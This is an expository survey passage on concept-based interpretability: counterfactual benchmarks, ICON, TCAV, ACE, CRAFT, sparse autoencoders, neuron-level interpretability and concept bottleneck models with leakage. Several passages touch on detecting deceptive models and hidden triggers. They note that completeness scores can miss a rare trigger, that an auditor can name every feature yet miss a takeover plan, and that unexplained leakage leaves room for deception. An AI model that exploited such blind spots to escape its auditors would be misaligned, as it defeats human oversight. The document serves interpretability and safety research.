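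Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that a human rewrite only approximates what the text would have been if the concept had been different. They generate texts from a causal model that they specify themselves. In this model, an equation computes each concept's value from the concepts that influence it and random noise. The language model GPT-4o then writes a text from these values, a few facts about a fictional author and a template. To change a concept, the researchers keep the noise, author and template, recompute every concept that depends on the changed one, and have GPT-4o write the text again with its randomness switched off. Their three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, posts about symptoms and personal statements by job applicants.

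They tested explanations of five models with two measures. The first is the error in the estimated effects, which is 0 for a perfect estimate. The second, order-faithfulness, is the share of comparisons in which the explanation correctly ranks two changes by their effect on an output, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the most similar texts that have the new value (best version) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
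| Have a language model rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erase the concept from the activations | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method judges similarity with a separate network trained for the same task and doesn't use the explained model's activations. This helped most when the explained model was of a similar kind to that network, with an error of 0.16 for one such model and 0.48 for GPT-4o. Erasure, which works much like amnesic probing, ranked changes no better than guessing, but the researchers could apply it only to the symptom posts and three of the models. TCAV was tested only as a component of ConceptShap, which ranks concepts for a whole model. In both examples that Toker and colleagues give, one of ConceptShap's top three concepts was among the true top three.

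Rewriting by a language model had done best in earlier work on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues explain the reversal by saying that people and language models both make minimal edits, so a method that imitates human editing scores well on a benchmark of human edits. But in a trial on the applicants' statements, telling the rewriting model which other concepts should change did not reduce its error, which was 0.57 with that instruction and 0.54 when it had to keep all other concepts fixed.

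The two benchmarks also measure different effects. In the causal model for job applicants, gender influences education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender also changes these. A lawyer who suspects discrimination would instead want to compare a man and a woman with the same qualifications. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests of explanations based on input features can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argues that the choice of test depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. An explanation of a concept's effect should likewise specify what else may change with the concept.

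With such pairs of texts, an auditor can measure a concept's effect without any explanation method. Changing an applicant's race moved GPT-4o's output by 0.42, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for three models trained on the data. Toker and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained GPT-4o to be less sensitive to demographic traits. However, changing a nurse's race in the interviews moved GPT-4o's output more than any other model's.

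### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

For some concepts, such as a person's sex in a brain scan, nobody can produce the counterfactual input. *ICON decomposition* introduces ICON, a method that uses only existing examples but considers all the concepts at once instead of one at a time. It estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

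The analyst needs a few hundred labelled examples. She puts the concept labels and the correct outcomes in one table and the activations in another. Partial least squares then finds weighted mixes of the labels and of the activations that vary together as much as possible. It subtracts each mix from its table and repeats the search on what remains, until a new pair would add less than 1%.

ICON next divides the variance of each activation mix among the labels, in order of their weights. The label with the largest weight gets all the variance it can explain, and each later label gets only what it adds. A concept's score is its total over all the mixes, as a share of the layer's variance. ICON counts the rest as unexplained, a sign that the analyst's list of concepts may be incomplete.

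Suppose a layer has a single unit, whose activation has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma. Rulers have a correlation of 0.6 with melanoma and are connected to the unit only through melanoma, so their correlation with the activation is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. On their own, rulers explain 0.54², or 29%, of the variance in the activation, and a probe would detect them. In ICON, melanoma comes first and explains 81% of the variance. Rulers explain no additional variance, and 19% remains unexplained.

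The order is a convention, as the researchers acknowledge, and it can hide a real shortcut. If the activation had a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma and 0.7 with rulers, melanoma would get 64% and rulers 8%. If rulers came first, they would get 49% and melanoma 23%. ICON reduces false alarms but may underrate shortcuts that correlate closely with the right answer, which are the ones that help a network most.

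The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images of coloured shapes. Of 100 concepts, 85 had no influence on the images, though many were correlated with a concept that did. They trained 90 networks and measured how far each method's division of importance among the concepts was from the true one, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Two layers before the logit, ICON's error was 0.34, and the best of seven other methods had 0.52. One layer later, the errors were 0.22 and 0.39. At the logit, a standard regression measure did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. When the correlation between irrelevant concepts and relevant ones rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them grew by a factor of at most 1.2.

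"Importance" here means the share of a layer's variance that comes from changing the concept, not the share of the effect on the output. Thirteen concepts that were visible in the images but irrelevant to the outcome made up 72% to 84% of the true importance two layers before the logit, but only 1% to 2% at the logit. So even a perfect ICON score for a hidden layer would mostly describe what the network encodes. The researchers advise following each concept through the layers, because the network probably doesn't use a concept that fades before the output.

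They did this with skin-cancer classifiers. They trained a network only on pictures that didn't show the edge of a microscope lens, then pasted artificial lenses into some of the melanoma pictures used for the audit. Because the training pictures showed no lenses, they took the correct importance of the lens in the network's last two layers to be zero. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance at both layers, even when lenses and melanoma had a correlation of 0.94. A linear probe gave it up to 12%, and this figure rose with the correlation. Two kinds of CAV gave it high and erratic scores.

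When the researchers trained another network with lenses on 90% of the melanoma pictures, the share of variance that ICON attributed to the lens at the output rose to 43%. That network was 7 percentage points more accurate on pictures with the added lenses than on the originals. The share of variance doesn't measure how many diagnoses would change without the lens.

The assumption about the clean network may also be wrong. A network can react to features that were absent from its training data, so a dark ring around a picture might shift its output. Comparing its outputs with and without the lens would measure the causal effect directly.

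ICON's developers ran all these tests themselves, and independent tests would be stronger evidence. But the team included Pahde and Dreyer, who had proposed pattern CAVs, one of the methods ICON outperformed, so the team probably implemented that method carefully.

They also checked some of ICON's results by other means. In a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans, ICON attributed the output mainly to sex. When the researchers retrained the network on scans from people among whom sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% (chance is 50%). This supports ICON's result, although the retrained network is not the one ICON explained.

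### How far the gradient helps TCAV

*ICON decomposition* treats probes and CAVs as making the same mistake, because both start by testing whether a concept is detectable in a layer. This criticism is partly unfair to TCAV, as the paper's supplement explains, because TCAV uses the gradient of the logit, while a probe ignores the rest of the network. That gradient is why TCAV could distinguish the two networks that differed only in their use of the ruler unit.

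This defence holds as long as the CAV represents rulers alone. If the CAV is entangled with melanoma, the logit can depend on the direction without depending on rulers. Similar entanglement probably explains the high scores for the colour of the bars.

With perfectly matched examples, TCAV comes close to measuring a causal effect. Suppose the auditor has each lesion photographed with and without a ruler. The difference of means, δ, is then the average change that a ruler causes in the activations. If δ is small, adding a ruler changes the logit by about ∇h · δ, which is the conceptual sensitivity times the length of δ. But an auditor with such pairs can compare the logits directly, without assuming that the change is small. The CAV is still useful for estimating the effect on pictures that have no partner, or for finding the layer at which the network responds to rulers.

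Changing the input is less informative for a concept such as "deceptive". Deception is something the model does, so an auditor can't add it to a prompt and leave everything else unchanged, as she could with a ruler in a photograph. She can make deception more likely, for example by offering the model a reward for it, but that also changes the incentive. She can instead erase or add the supposed direction for deception in the model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

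## Finding concepts without a list drawn up in advance

If a skin-lesion classifier relies on the ink that one clinic uses to mark lesions, TCAV will not reveal this unless someone thinks to test for ink. This limitation is more serious in alignment, because a model's most dangerous property may be one its developers did not foresee. Several methods therefore find candidate concepts automatically, and people name them afterwards.

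### Clustering pieces of pictures

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which proposes concepts for one class at a time and scores them with TCAV. ACE first cuts pictures of the class into pieces at several scales, so a piece may be a patch of texture, a wheel or most of a vehicle. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool that includes ACE, uses 50 pictures per class by default and cuts each picture three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces, for a total of 7,250.

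ACE enlarges each piece to the network's usual input size and records its activations at a chosen layer. The k-means algorithm then groups pieces with similar activations. It starts with k centres, assigns each piece to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its pieces, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. *ConceptExplainer* uses ten groups.

Next, ACE discards pieces that are unlike the rest of their group. In an example from Ghorbani and colleagues, almost every picture of a police van includes asphalt, so pieces of asphalt should form a coherent group. Grass may appear in only one picture, so ACE should drop it. ACE then uses the remaining pieces in each group as concept examples for a CAV and ranks the groups by TCAV score.

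Dropping outliers makes the groups easier to name, but it also removes rare concepts by design. Suppose 1% of the police vans carry a small sticker that greatly raises the logit. A sample of 50 pictures would contain no stickers about 60% of the time, and otherwise usually just one or two, too few to form a group. ACE is also limited to concepts that occupy a region of the picture, so it would have trouble with a relation, such as a rider sitting on a horse, if it had cut the rider and the horse into separate segments.

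### Splitting activations into parts

k-means puts each piece in exactly one group, although a picture of a wheel on wet asphalt shows at least two things. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, writes the activations as a sum of parts instead. Let A be a table with one row of activations per image patch. CRAFT looks for two smaller tables, U and W, that have no negative entries and satisfy

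A ≈ UW.

Each row of W is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept one patch contains. Suppose a layer has three units, the direction for wheels is (2, 0, 1) and the direction for windows is (0, 1, 1). A patch with activations (4, 1, 3) then contains the wheel concept with weight 2 and the window concept with weight 1.

Because no entry is negative, the parts cannot cancel each other out. Principal component analysis, an older way of splitting up data, allows negative amounts and might return a direction for "more wheel and less window", which is harder to name. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) credits this use of non-negative parts to an earlier method, ICE, whose developers found the resulting concepts more interpretable than those from k-means or principal components. The method needs non-negative activations,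 so it does not work on vision transformers.

CRAFT repeats the factorisation at earlier layers of the network to split concepts into sub-concepts. It ranks concepts with a sensitivity analysis, which varies the amount of each concept and measures how much the output changes. This covers larger changes than TCAV's tiny step along a CAV, so a concept whose effect has levelled off can still count as important.

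### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

It is hard to find concepts by looking at single units because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to apparently unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that partly overlaps with others.

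Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a later layer that replaces negative numbers with zero recovers the right concept. If the first two concepts are present, each with strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so those two appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts occur together. The first unit's activation changes with all three concepts, so the unit looks polysemantic even though each concept has its own direction.

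A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a language model with a single layer. An SAE is a second network with two steps:

f = max(0, Ea + b)

â = Df + c

Here a is the vector of activations, and f is a much longer vector of feature activations. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with length one, and â is the reconstruction of a. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise the following loss over a large number of activation vectors:

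‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activations. In the example above, feature activations of (1, 0, 0) reproduce (1, 0) exactly. So do (2, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero. The penalty on activations is λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first, which has a single active feature.

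The penalty also makes feature activations slightly too small. With λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first feature's activation is 0.9 instead of 1, because the lower activation adds 0.01 of reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.02. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest feature activations.

Anthropic researchers later applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They reported on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that some of the features they found might be relevant to safety, but called this research very preliminary.

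SAE features are only numbered, so researchers have to label them. They typically collect the passages that activate a feature most and ask a language model what those passages have in common. They can test the label by having another model use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature. Different labellers can disagree. In Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, one model labelled a Qwen3-32B feature "the impact, the most, the risks", while another's label for the same feature described very common words such as "the" and "is".

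Labels based on the strongest activations can also be too narrow. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers who looked more closely found that a feature they had labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. Researchers who use an SAE therefore still need to check that a direction matches its label.

### Do the concepts account for the output?

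A set of discovered concepts can look sensible and still leave out most of what the model uses. Yeh and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure called completeness, which asks how much of the model's accuracy the concepts preserve. They compute how strongly each concept is present in an input, train a small two-layer network to rebuild the activations from these amounts, and run the rest of the model on the rebuilt activations. If the accuracy is p for the original model, q for the rebuilt version and r for random guessing, then

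completeness = (q − r) / (p − r).

With p = 0.9, q = 0.7 and r = 0.1, completeness is 0.75. Their method, ConceptSHAP, looks for concepts that maximize completeness. It then divides the total among them using Shapley values, which average the gain from adding a concept over every order in which the concepts can be added. Suppose one concept alone gives 0.6, another alone gives 0.5, and both together give 0.8. The first concept adds 0.6 on its own and 0.3 when added after the second, so its share is the average, 0.45. The second concept's share is 0.35.

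Low completeness is a useful sign that the list of concepts is missing something, but high completeness is less reassuring for safety, because rare behaviour has little effect on accuracy. If a hidden trigger changes the model's answer on one input in a thousand, a list that omits the trigger can still have a completeness above 0.99.

Kumar and Ahuja object that the network that rebuilds the activations can do work that the concepts should do. They argue that a reader should be able to get from the explanation to the output by simple arithmetic. Their measure, SURF, therefore multiplies the amount of each concept by its stated importance for a class and adds up the products:

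ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ

Here cᵢₖ is the amount of the kth concept found for class i, αᵢₖ is its importance, and ŷᵢ is the predicted logit. SURF compares these predictions with the model's logits for all classes. It also converts both to probabilities and measures the share of probability that would have to move between classes for the two to match, from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible error).

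SURF applies only at a network's last layer, where the logits are weighted sums of the activations, so the layer's own weights are a perfect explanation. Kumar and Ahuja used this explanation to test the measures. Randomising the importances raised SURF's probability error from 0 to 0.862, and randomising the concepts as well raised it to 0.883. ICE's measure still gave a perfect score with random importances, because it doesn't use them. In one version of the ConceptSHAP measure, the rebuilt model predicted the same class as the original for 9% of pictures when the explanation was perfect and 97.6% when it was random.

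They then applied SURF to seven methods. In the main test, each method found five concepts per class for a ResNet-50 that recognises objects. CDISCO uses a singular value decomposition to find directions, while MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept as a flat subspace instead of a single direction.

| Method | Mean logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
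| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Even the best method, the SAE, put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On a second task, estimating people's ages from photographs, the SAE's predictions differed from the model's by an average of 3.67 years, compared with 32.6 years for CDISCO. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily as the number of concepts grew, and their gains soon levelled off.

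CRAFT usually got the top class right but had almost the same probability error as a random explanation. This can happen if the predicted logits are much too small, which makes the probabilities nearly even. CRAFT's importances come from a sensitivity analysis and aren't meant as weights, so part of the error may be a matter of scale. Scale can't explain all of it, however, because CRAFT also ranked the classes poorly. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.068 with the model's own, compared with 0.366 for the SAE.

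Kumar and Ahuja also point out that most of these methods learn the concepts for a class only from pictures of that class, so they do badly on other pictures. This matters when a user asks why the network chose "zebra" over "horse", because the answer requires a correct account of both logits. An explanation of why a picture is a zebra arguably need not predict the logit for an unrelated class such as "piano".

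Earlier papers often tested concepts by deleting them. The ACE paper, for instance, covered a concept's pixels with grey and measured the drop in accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja consider such tests unreliable because a grey patch may remove other concepts too, and because the network may behave unpredictably on pictures unlike its training data.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Nobody knows which features an SAE should find in a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data built from known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may differ from this data, but the result shows that training an SAE to reconstruct activations sparsely does not guarantee that it finds the right directions.

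Another approach is to test whether SAEs are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported using them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts of a different kind from those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which performed very well and took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. In an earlier update, it had listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

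*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of probing tasks. SAEs sometimes beat the simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers then got similar results without them.

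These findings are less surprising given that an SAE computes its features from the same activations that a probe receives, so it can lose information but cannot add any. SAEs might still have helped, because a detector built from a few meaningful features might ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of prompt. One defence of SAEs is that this idea may itself be wrong, in which case a better set of interpretable features would have failed too. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* leaves room for another defence, that some future form of SAE may prove useful even if current ones are not.

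The most important limitation is that the researchers already knew they wanted to detect harmful intent and had labelled examples of it, which are the conditions where a probe works best. The argument for SAEs is that they can find properties nobody has thought to label, and a detection test that uses labels provides little evidence about that.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that the team had moved away from trying to understand models completely. It now prefers work it can check on measurable tasks connected to a safety goal.

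### Does each neuron already have one job?

SAEs are necessary only if a model's own units are too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argues that most units are not. He helped propose superposition but now thinks that he and others misread the evidence for it. He now interprets the unit for cats and cars as a detector of V shapes. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

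For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of neurons in Qwen3-32B. These neurons are the hidden units of the model's MLP layers, which process each piece of text separately. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign as its own "pole". He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

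The estimate depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this spread to related meanings "recursive generalization" and counts them as one job, but someone else could reasonably count two. He acknowledges that the share changes with the thresholds, especially with how many weak activations one includes. For example, a "Titanic" neuron responds strongly to the ship, but its weak activations include other voyages and steam engines.

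In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90% figure. The 1.7% came from GPT-2 XL, a much older model. For that same model, Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Better tools may explain much of that increase, but a looser standard could also contribute.

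Goodfire published more systematic tests in November 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9%. AI agents then described each neuron they studied, and another model used these descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles the passages that activate a neuron.

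In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations. The simulation repaired 73% as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible simulation could have. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, extended the switching-off test to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the loss within the same 2.9%, but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number for each piece of text rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, nobody could read that many for each word. The post did not test the 90% estimate, though inneratom-ai plans to.

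Neurons also appear to mix fewer unrelated concepts when researchers examine what they contribute to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promoted the word "John" for two inputs with little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. However, making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

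Nanda called Goodfire's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Hindustan Times reports that he also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could combine with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. The same objection applies to SAE features and to the groups that ACE finds, because an auditor can name every one of them and still miss what some of them do together.

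Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network, because understanding each neuron narrows down what its neighbours could be doing. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata calls "deception" a useful starting point but expects the parts behind deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that researchers will discover only by examining the network.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on safety tasks. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as SAEs had done at DeepMind. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models given extra training, a task for which the auditor has no labelled examples.

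## Models built to decide through named concepts

All the methods so far explain networks that were not trained to use particular concepts. Developers design a concept bottleneck model around such concepts from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, including TCAV's first author Been Kim, revived this older idea for deep networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Each concept has a known place in the network, and the model's answer depends on the value stored there, though that value may not represent the concept it is labeled with.

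### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, g, turns an input x into a predicted value for each concept on a list. The second, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the answer is f(g(x)). To build one, a developer can resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept. Every training example needs concept labels, c, and the correct answer, y.

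One loss, L_C, measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and another, L_Y, measures how far the answer is from the correct one. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training with them:

- Independent training minimises L_C(g(x), c) and L_Y(f(c), y) separately. The second part learns from the true concepts and receives predicted ones only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first and then minimises L_Y(f(g(x)), y) with g fixed, so f can learn to allow for g's usual mistakes.
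- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λL_C(g(x), c). A small λ puts the answer ahead of the concepts, and with λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested models that decide through named concepts on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

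| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, but it lowered accuracy on the bird task by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. The bottleneck models predicted the bird attributes more accurately, getting about 3% wrong, compared with 9% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

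In a further test, the researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint bottleneck model misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck model was less likely to associate it with any one of them. Its error rate was still high, so the concepts only partly protected it from relying on the background.

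### Correcting one concept on a knee X-ray

Suppose the second part of a model computes the arthritis grade as 0.3 + 0.7 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs. For one X-ray, the first part predicts a narrowing of 1 and a spur severity of 2, so the grade is 2.0. A doctor sees that the apparent spur is an artefact of the image. She sets its value to 0, which is called an intervention, and the second part runs again and lowers the grade to 1.0. With a linear probe, she could have read off the same mistaken value, but she would have had no clear way to change it alone and see the effect on the grade.

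Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with their recorded labels. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error in the knee grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all ten were corrected, because the second part had learned from the recorded labels.

No doctors took part, and the labels probably made the results look better than they were. Radiologists had recorded these signs, except for narrowing, only for patients who had at some point reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the researchers set the signs to zero for everyone else. A label above zero for one of these signs therefore gave a hint about the grade that a doctor's fresh reading of the X-ray would not.

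An intervention also shows only how the model's prediction changes, not how treatment would affect the knee. If swelling often accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting a "swelling" value can make the predicted grade more accurate even though reducing the swelling would not help the joint.

In the knee experiment, when λ was only 0.01, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. The second part of the model apparently depended on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

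### Leakage

Concept scores can carry extra information that the answer layer learns to use, which researchers call leakage. Suppose that, for knees with a bone spur, a model gives "bone spur" a probability of 0.9 when the arthritis is severe and 0.7 when it is mild. Both scores correctly indicate a spur, but the answer layer has learned to treat 0.9 as a sign of severe arthritis and 0.7 as a sign of mild arthritis. If a doctor confirms the spur by setting the score to 1, the model will predict severe arthritis, whatever the rest of the knee looks like.

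Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give an example from cancer care. A model recommends treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. Joint training rewards the model for encoding any clue about spread in its concept scores. A clinician who corrects the grade then also overwrites the clue encoded in that score, and the recommendation may change for no medical reason.

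Their main measure of leakage compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here cᵢ is the true value of concept i, ĉᵢ is its predicted score and y is the correct answer. The entropy H(y) measures how uncertain the answer is, and the mutual information I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A second score makes the same kind of comparison between pairs of concepts.

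Suppose the answer is "yes" if at least one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time, independently. Knowing whether the first concept is present then removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. If the model's predicted score for that concept fully determines the answer, it removes 100%, and the leakage score is the difference, 0.62. When Parisini and colleagues trained models on a task of this form with λ = 0.01, the predicted scores for the first concept were distributed more like the answer than like the concept.

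Ordinary accuracy figures can fail to reveal this. In one comparison on computer-generated pictures of shapes, two models that differed only in λ (0.1 and 0.01) both had an accuracy of 1.000 on the concepts and on the answer. When the researchers gave both models the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 did as well as an answer layer trained on true concepts, while the model with λ = 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short.

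Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, one of only two datasets of real pictures. An older leakage measure did worse on all eight. Parisini and colleagues acknowledge that the shortfall is an imperfect sign of leakage, because a model can respond well to corrections and still leak. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another measure based on information theory, tested mostly on synthetic data. The measure's stability depended on the classifier used to estimate the information.

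### Attempts to stop leakage, and a defence of it

The simplest remedy is to train the two parts independently and round every concept score to 0 or 1. In the bone-spur example, 0.9 and 0.7 both become 1, so the hidden signal disappears. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this rounding ad hoc. Rounding can also greatly reduce accuracy if the list of concepts omits something important.

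Concept embedding models go the other way and give each concept more room. For every input, the model computes two vectors per concept, c⁺ for "present" and c⁻ for "absent", and a probability p that the concept is present. The answer layer receives the mixture

ĉ = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻.

To intervene, a user sets p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Developers make random corrections of this kind during training so that the model learns to respond to them. These models are often as accurate as ordinary networks. However, the model computes both vectors from the input, so they can contain almost any information about it. Setting p to 1 for "black wings" selects a vector that may also describe the beak or the background. Parisini and colleagues argue that most of the gain in accuracy comes from this extra information.

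In *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that concept vectors changed considerably when they put the same birds on new backgrounds. The vectors for one concept also varied widely from bird to bird. Their own model trains a separate component to absorb information irrelevant to the concepts, and it makes the vectors for the same concept more similar across pictures. They report that it outperformed earlier models, especially on changed backgrounds.

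Some models use prototypes, which *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) defines as representative training examples or parts of them. A hooked beak, for example, could be a prototype for parrots. Users can see the prototype that the model compares a new picture with, which tells them more than a label would. But a similarity score is still a continuous number, so it can leak information in the same way as a probability.

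In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who was first author on the paper that introduced concept embedding models, argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists nearly always omit something important in practice. A reptile, for example, is hard to identify without the concept "scales". He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the listed concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the model that an intervention changes. To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the model's final prediction when every listed concept is set to its true value.

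His main example identifies birds from only 22 attributes. An independently trained bottleneck model was right 47.6% of the time. A model with 500 additional units that had no assigned meaning was right 73.3% of the time, predicted the attributes about equally well and responded better to corrections. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two answer layers. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting points. Without the extra loss term, the average was 2.0.

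This shows that leakage need not ruin interventions. It is weaker evidence that the model is readable, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. After several corrections, the leaky model was more accurate than the other model with all 22 attributes correct, so it must have used information beyond those attributes. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a model without leakage explains no more and is less accurate. This is a good argument for someone identifying birds, but an overseer looking for deception has more reason to worry about the unexplained part. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn but sets this aside as a problem for neural networks in general.

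### Bottlenecks for existing models

Training a bottleneck model from scratch requires concept labels for the whole training set. Yuksekgonul and colleagues' post-hoc concept bottleneck avoids this by starting from an existing network. It scores each concept by taking the dot product of the network's activations with that concept's CAV, then trains a simple classifier on the scores.

Any fault in the CAVs also affects the concept scores computed from them. Suppose the CAV for narrowing is (1, 0) and the CAV for spurs is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 1) then give a score of 3 for narrowing and 2.6 for spurs. If a doctor sets the narrowing score to 0, the spur score stays at 2.6, although 1.8 of it comes from the first activation, which represents narrowing.

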